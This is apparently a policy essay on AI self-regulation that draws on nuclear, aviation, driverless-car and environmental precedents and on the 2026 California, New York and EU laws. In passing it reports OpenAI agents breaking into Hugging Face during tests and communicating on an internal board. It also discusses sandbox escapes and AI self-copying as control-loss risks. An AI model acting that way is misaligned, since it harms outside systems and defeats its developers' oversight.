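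AI has an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks, and it helped create a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Spreading lessons in this way is one of a regulator's jobs, but the founders did not set the Forum up to inspect or rate its members. xAI was also not among those six companies.

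The small number of leading developers is an advantage. INPO had 27 members in 2007, whereas six companies signed the Joint Commitment. The six chief executives could easily meet in one room and see one another's ratings.

AI developers would have more to lose by cooperating than nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most US utilities had a regional monopoly and charged prices that state regulators set, so a utility lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers. INPO also depends on engineers borrowed from utilities, and a Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI's training systems might learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Permanent inspectors barred from joining a rival would reduce that risk, but their knowledge would soon go out of date.

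An American industry body also has no power over Chinese companies, whose best openly released models are only some months behind. Nuclear operators face a similar problem, because the Fukushima accident in Japan damaged the industry worldwide. The international association they created reviews plants in many countries. But American AI developers, unlike American utilities, can lose customers to careless foreign competitors.

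AI developers also have no collective insurer that reads their safety reports, and no law makes them share the cost of one another's accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's competitors owed nothing and may have gained customers. Developers could create part of this pressure themselves by forming a mutual insurer with the right to see inspection reports. A careful company might hesitate to join because it would also be insuring its most reckless competitors.

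The threat of closure is also weaker for AI. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, which also suffers when one firm fails. Governments could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity, but they consider banks essential, so bankers had less reason to fear that one firm's recklessness would close the whole industry. The US government treats leadership in AI as a national goal, which puts AI closer to banking in this respect.

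AI developers may still share a reputation. A serious accident at one could revive the push for federal legislation, and the summer's incidents at several companies seem to have partly done so. Nobody appears to have measured how much an incident at one AI developer harms the others. Several developers now have listed shares, so researchers could repeat Barnett and King's study with them.

The most important missing part is a regulator with powers like the NRC's. Trump expects the accord's signatories to police one another. But a developer with the worst rating would face only embarrassment and perhaps a difficult board meeting, and it might decide to accept both.

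### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Even developers that want to restrain one another have to consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually tolerate joint research and safety standards if the benefits outweigh any harm to competition. They are much harsher on agreements to limit output, and a joint pause in releasing models could look like one.

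Safety motives are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society told the US Supreme Court that it had banned engineers from bidding against one another on price because price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not overrule that decision by saying that competition was unsafe. A judge could treat an agreement among developers to pause briefly and fix a dangerous model differently, but no developer can be sure of that in advance.

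On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Expressing the same opinion in public is not in itself an agreement, and companies may lawfully lobby together for a new law, so the subscribers would have to prove that the companies had agreed to act. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives away from any meeting about slowing development. Eleven days after the suit was filed, the leaders of all four companies, Meta and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment, which requires them to meet regularly about safety standards.

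Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. They may both be right, because the need for a waiver depends largely on what the companies want to discuss. They can probably exchange warnings about a new kind of attack under existing law, but agreeing to hold back their next models for three months would carry far more legal risk.

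In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether AI developers should be exempt from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect companies that used safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals, and Congress might find it hard to withdraw. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct. Regulators could advise, for example, that developers may share incident reports and test methods but must keep prices and release dates to themselves.

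Guidance shows companies what the government's own lawyers are likely to challenge, but it does not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers, who can claim three times their losses if they win. It would therefore help most with exchanges of information that already carry fairly little legal risk, and least with a joint pause.

Joint punishment is risky too, because leading developers that agreed to deny a reckless competitor computing power might be organising an illegal boycott, however dangerous the competitor's models were. Each company can lawfully pause by itself, as Anthropic did in November, but it then bears all the losses. A regulator with authority from Congress could order every developer to pause at once, without any agreement among the companies.

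## Companies that certify their own products: aircraft and driverless cars

The FAA can ground every aircraft of one design on the same day, a power that no US agency has over frontier AI. Yet the manufacturer's own employees do most of the work of checking that a new airliner meets the rules. Carmakers have even more freedom, because they certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before selling them.

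### How Boeing employees approve Boeing designs

Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises employees of an aircraft maker to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. A Boeing engineer might review a colleague's test results for a brake and then sign for the FAA that the brake complies. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the FAA called these employees authorised representatives. The agency chooses which approvals to delegate and remains responsible for the aircraft's final certificate.

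The practice of letting manufacturers certify parts of their own aircraft is more than 50 years old, and regulators in other countries use it too. The FAA delegates this work because its staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers know their own product best. Company employees are meant to handle familiar, low-risk items so that the FAA's engineers can examine whatever is new or critical to safety. By 2018 four US manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

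The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) changed who manages these employees. Previously the FAA had appointed them one by one, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new rule let the FAA authorise a whole unit inside a company, and let experienced companies appoint the unit's members themselves. At Boeing, managers and advisers now stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the agency would receive fewer separate inquiries. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one for every 60 or so representatives.

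Under delegation, US airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. A regulator can therefore leave most of the checking to companies and still oversee a very safe industry. How much delegation contributed is unclear, because pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and incident reporting all help to prevent crashes. The figure also covers only US airlines, so it leaves out both 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines flying an aircraft that Boeing designed and the FAA certified.

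### How a risky system passed inspection

The fullest account of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used data from a sensor on the outside of the fuselage that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

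| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could find |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard about it |
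| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed | Hours later Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative warned about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, and colleagues discounted the warning | The representative did not tell the FAA |
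| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet | Nothing until after the first crash, because a representative had agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 |

Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds.

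Money and deadlines influenced several of these decisions. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Drawing attention to MCAS would have made that requirement more likely. Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. Its managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and after the first flight they rewarded the chief project engineer with stock for keeping to the schedule.

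Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of the project's 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The delegated work included safety documents for MCAS that the FAA had at first kept for itself. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

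The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, even though one of its analyses in December 2018 estimated that an uncorrected fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and all 157 people on board died, which brought the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

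### Was delegation to blame?

The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. But the main argument for delegation is expertise, and some of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing had used theirs to notice the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and the warning in June 2016 described much of what later went wrong. Those warnings stayed inside Boeing, where colleagues who had a schedule to meet decided how to respond.

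In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. They had reason to be cautious, since Boeing paid their salaries and supervised their work. Under the Joint Commitment, an AI developer would likewise pay and supervise its internal safety team, but the team would not have even a nominal duty to represent a regulator.

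Relying only on government inspectors would not have solved every problem. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other design questions, including lightning protection on the 787. The agency's penalties were also small. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement cases against Boeing for an initial $12 million, after a period in which the company had made more than $80 billion in gross profit. A different committee, which the Transportation Department appointed after the crashes, recommended improving delegation rather than abolishing it.

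Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification followed the rules. The Transportation Department's Inspector General largely agreed in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), but found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Nothing required Boeing to report the test pilot's 10-second result, so an audit of whether Boeing followed the process might have found no violations.

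### Delegation after the crashes

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and issuing them is the last step in production. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also made it illegal for managers to interfere with the FAA's representatives, and gave the FAA a say in choosing them. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

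The law also created a panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, with members from NASA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers. In February 2024 the panel reported that a reorganisation at Boeing had made retaliation against representatives less likely, but that it could still happen, for example through decisions about pay. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing.

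In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The design was sound, but neither Boeing's inspectors nor the FAA had caught the mistake in the factory. A later Inspector General audit found that the FAA's methods limited its ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*).

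The FAA has since returned much of the delegated work to Boeing. It renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years in May 2025, and that September it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. In July 2026 it allowed Boeing to certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

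Alternating weeks between Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors was a sensible trial, somewhat like the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat. It might have shown if Boeing's staff were more lenient. But they knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so the result is weaker evidence of how they will behave once the comparison ends. The trial also covered the final check on each finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a flaw in the design.

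### Cars that need no federal licence

The US government checks new cars less than new aircraft before they enter use. Under a 1966 law, a car's manufacturer certifies that it meets federal standards, such as those for brakes, lights and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some models after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls. No federal standard covers how well a computer drives, so a company that installs its own driving software in an ordinary car does not have to prove to the federal government that the software can recognise a pedestrian.

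The states already license human drivers, and some now require permits for driverless cars too. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for commercial use. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Other states have required much less, and companies have moved to take advantage of this.

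### Uber in Arizona

Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without a California permit. When the state cancelled the cars' registrations, Uber took them to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed the company.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, travelling at about 39 miles an hour, hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It kept discarding its record of her movement and never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

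The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit and killed Herzberg. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such cases, because false alarms had been causing sudden braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

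The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also identified failings at Uber's self-driving division that had made distraction likely and dangerous. The division had no safety department or safety manager. It had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, leaving a single person to watch a system that rarely needed help, and it seldom checked recordings from the driver-facing camera. The NTSB attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture.

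The NTSB also blamed Arizona's transport department for overseeing the testing too lightly. The state had not required Uber to submit a safety plan or show how it would keep its drivers alert. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and that it review them before testing on public roads. The investigators put the driver's mistake first but did not treat it as the only cause, since a company can predict that people will lose concentration when they have little to do.

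Uber had received smaller warnings. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves, although in most of these other drivers had run into them. Five days before Herzberg's death, a manager in the division emailed senior colleagues to complain that the cars were having too many accidents. No outside body could require Uber to act on these warnings.

### What Cruise told the regulators

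Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under Californian permits. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

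More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's representatives met officials the next day. At those meetings, the representatives tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting it. None of them mentioned to the officials that the car had dragged the woman. A law firm hired by Cruise found that they had meant to let the video "speak for itself". The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that the representatives had intended to deceive.

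California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the car's second movement from another government agency and received the full video from Cruise on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended the company's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Within days Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars across the country. It then recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

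The later federal penalties were modest. Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and another $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted to filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only reason, but losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

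Cruise's engineers knew what their car had done much earlier than California officials did. But once the officials found out, they could withdraw a permit the company needed without having to prove in court that Cruise had been negligent or wait for its board to act.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the best evidence of safety in the industry. It tests each new version of its system against its own approval guidelines before release. It also maintains a safety case explaining why its methods are adequate and why no unreasonable risk remains. Like AI developers, Waymo decides for itself which risks are unreasonable. But its cars then drive millions of miles in public view, and their safety record shows whether its judgement was sound.

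By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
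| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

In September 2026 Waymo began to express its safety comparison with human drivers as a number of crashes avoided (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The company estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same 271 million miles. The reduction is largest where a careful driver has most control. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

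The human benchmark comes from police records and needs several adjustments. Waymo excludes motorways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that it assumes police never hear about. Without the last adjustment, the human rate would be 0.68 × 3.77, or about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

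Matching the districts may matter more. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A mistake in the benchmark could therefore change a city's result considerably. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day. Its benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating the average does not prove its cars are safer than a sober and attentive person.

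There is little evidence on whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo has had about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, but the company does not compare deaths separately. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

Waymo's researchers devised these methods themselves, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published them in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, published an outside check. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according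 to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Waymo lists the institute as a research partner, so the check is not entirely independent, but the insurers that fund the institute lose money if they misjudge who crashes.

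Crash counts also omit dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December. No child was hit, so these cases would not have affected any figure in the table.

### Why the public can check the figures

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that it is legally required to file, although the company says it shares its safety data voluntarily. Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including many that cause only minor damage, and it can investigate an operator whose reports look incomplete. Waymo publishes the reference number of each report it counts, so researchers can look for omissions. The federal rule does not require operators to report miles driven, which are needed to calculate a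 crash rate. Waymo discloses its mileage by choice, and a company that did not would be much harder to judge.

Even with these rules, crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers (Hughes, 2026, *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*). State permits fill some of the gaps. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used figures that companies must file with California's Public Utilities Commission to show that Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in the state in September 2026. The filings also showed that nearly half of Waymo's miles there carried no passenger, a figure the company had little reason to advertise.

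Permits and reports also support each other. A report may reveal a danger that justifies suspending a permit, and the possibility of suspension gives a company a strong reason to report honestly. Cruise left out the worst part of its crash despite a legal duty to report, but the state learned of that part in less than two weeks.

### What frontier AI lacks

Minor accidents are frequent enough for people to judge a driverless car long before it has driven far enough to reveal its rate of fatal crashes. If a car drives some distance without a given kind of crash, the rule used earlier for test flights gives an upper limit on its true rate of such crashes. The table shows how far it would have to drive without a crash of each kind to demonstrate a lower rate than human drivers, using Waymo's benchmark for injuries and the national rate for deaths.

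| Outcome | Human rate | Distance needed without a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million miles |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
| Death | about 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million miles |

A company can therefore learn from injuries about 300 times faster than from deaths. This is useful because the same skills, such as noticing a cyclist and braking in time, prevent both minor injuries and deaths.

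Frontier AI models also fail often in small ways, and developers learn from these failures. But a model that never deletes a customer's files by mistake might still help somebody build a weapon, because preventing the two failures takes different abilities and safeguards. Developers would learn more from small failures about the risk of losing control of a model. An agent that escapes a sandbox to finish a test may be showing a milder form of the behaviour that people fear most, although nobody knows how often the mild form leads to the severe one.

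Some AI risks also lack a human baseline for comparison. People broadly accept the existing risk of driving, so there is a good case for allowing a driverless car that crashes far less often than human drivers do. A similar comparison is possible for some AI work, since a human programmer might delete the wrong database just as an AI agent might. But there is no human equivalent to an AI system escaping its developer's control, for example by copying itself across thousands of servers.

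Car crashes are hard to hide, because they leave wreckage, witnesses and hospital records. OpenAI's agents used a message board inside the company for two months before their break-in harmed anyone outside. Harm from an AI model can also be hard to trace to the model, for example when a criminal uses its advice and never mentions it.

Finally, a car crash usually harms only a few people. California could allow a few hundred driverless cars, watch them and suspend the permits after one terrible accident. That approach works only if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from. The worst risks of AI resemble MCAS more than ordinary driving errors, because a new system can behave well for months until an unusual combination of events exposes a flaw that every copy shares. Even with MCAS, there was one warning, on the flight to Jakarta the day before the first crash, but the next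 crew never heard how the earlier pilots had saved the aircraft.

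## Liability, disclosure laws and other legal pressure

No US agency licenses frontier AI models, but developers still have to answer to courts, attorneys general and a few new laws. When a company decides whether to delay a launch or write down an engineer's worry, its lawyers will ask how the decision would look in a later lawsuit or investigation. Each kind of legal pressure affects such decisions differently:

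| Pressure | Who applies it | What it can change inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Injured people and businesses | Gives a reason to test more before release, and sometimes a reason to keep worries out of writing |
| Disclosure duties | State attorneys general, the European Commission | Attach a fine to breaking a published safety framework |
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Makes marketing staff check safety claims against what engineers do |
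| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission, investors | Makes listed companies describe their risks accurately |
| Insurance | Insurers | Puts a price on poor controls, if the insurer can see them |

Consumer protection law can make a voluntary promise binding. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for weapons risks and then skips a test, the FTC can treat that as deception even if nobody was hurt. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires outside assessments. A company that breaks the order faces fines.

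Securities law protects investors rather than people harmed by a company's products. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it already knew that MCAS needed fixing. In 2022 it paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors. The charges concerned Boeing's statements, not the aircraft's design. A company can also satisfy securities law by describing a danger without reducing it, and investors who buy shares after reading the description will find it harder to claim later that they were misled. Duball reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and conceded that its models' growing autonomy could increase the potential for harm.

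### Promises to self-regulate under the Clean Air Act

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for plants that agree to check their own compliance systematically and report any violations they find. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) uses records from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to examine when such commitments led to better compliance, and how public enforcement affected them.

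Plants were more likely to keep their promise if inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Inspections may help willing companies follow through, while companies that volunteer under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

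An earlier study by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), found that plants in the programme had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for plants with clean records, but there was none for plants with bad ones. Regulators seem to have noticed the difference, because they cut back inspections only at the plants with clean records.

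Plants chose whether to join, so some of the improvement may reflect good managers who would have cleaned up anyway. Improvement among the worst plants may also have gone undetected. Still, these results give some reason to doubt that self-regulation will reform a careless company.

Toffel and Short also explain why a regulator should distrust promises that are easy to make. A promise separates careful companies from careless ones only if the careless ones would lose too much by faking it. Reporting its own violation hurts a company, whereas joining most voluntary programmes demands almost nothing. By that standard, signing the Joint Commitment reveals little about an AI developer, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra reveals more. The environmental regulators could also use years of inspection records to judge which plants to trust, but nobody has comparable records for AI developers.

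### What frontier developers must do by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. Every three months, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review. These summaries give the state some information about models that have not yet been released to the public.

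Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California's law defines an incident narrowly. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) lists loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceptively gets around its developer's controls outside testing. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In the best-known AI incident of the year, OpenAI's agents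 broke into Hugging Face, but they injured nobody and escaped during a test. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the incident under this law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). But New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office could respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature, which makes it the closest thing to an AI regulator in either state.

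The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, fine developers and, if necessary, order a model off the European market. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but must still obey the law.

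| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable since | January 2026 | From January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Maximum fine for one violation by a company with $20 billion in revenue | $1 million | $3 million | $600 million |
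| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

A $1 million fine would not persuade a large developer to spend $1 billion on safety. California's law relies more on publicity and the embarrassment of breaking a written promise, but a company can reduce that risk by promising less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A company could avoid similar disputes by making its framework vaguer.

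These laws have a short enforcement record. California's emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, so the public does not yet know how many reports the office has received.

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge any that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies must persuade a court or Congress must pass a law. Attempts in Congress have failed more than once, including in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

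### Protection for staff who report a danger

California's law also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger to public safety. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem in someone else's project might not qualify, although other employment laws might help.

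An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight reports that the remedies are limited to injunctions and legal fees. A judge could order the company to rehire the employee, but the employee could not use this law to recover the value of lost shares, which at a leading AI developer may be worth far more than the salary. The attorney general also has no inspectors to send to the company when a tip arrives.

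### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

On the day the six companies signed the Joint Commitment, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, and it seeks an injunction rather than damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

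A California law in force since January bars a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI cannot simply blame its agents. But the computer-crime law applies to people who access a system knowingly, and LASST, which is suing OpenAI, still has to show that somebody at the company knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers acted with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". LASST points to OpenAI's decision to run the tests without its usual safeguards against hacking. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

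Hugging Face, the obvious victim, is not a party to the case. LASST's founder attributes Hugging Face's silence to unspecified "structural reasons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST is suing over its own losses, although Duball describes the case as a class action. It must therefore prove that it was injured itself, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. A judge could dismiss the suit for lack of such an injury without deciding who is responsible for an escaped agent. If LASST won, a later break-in could put OpenAI in contempt of court, a more immediate threat than another lawsuit.

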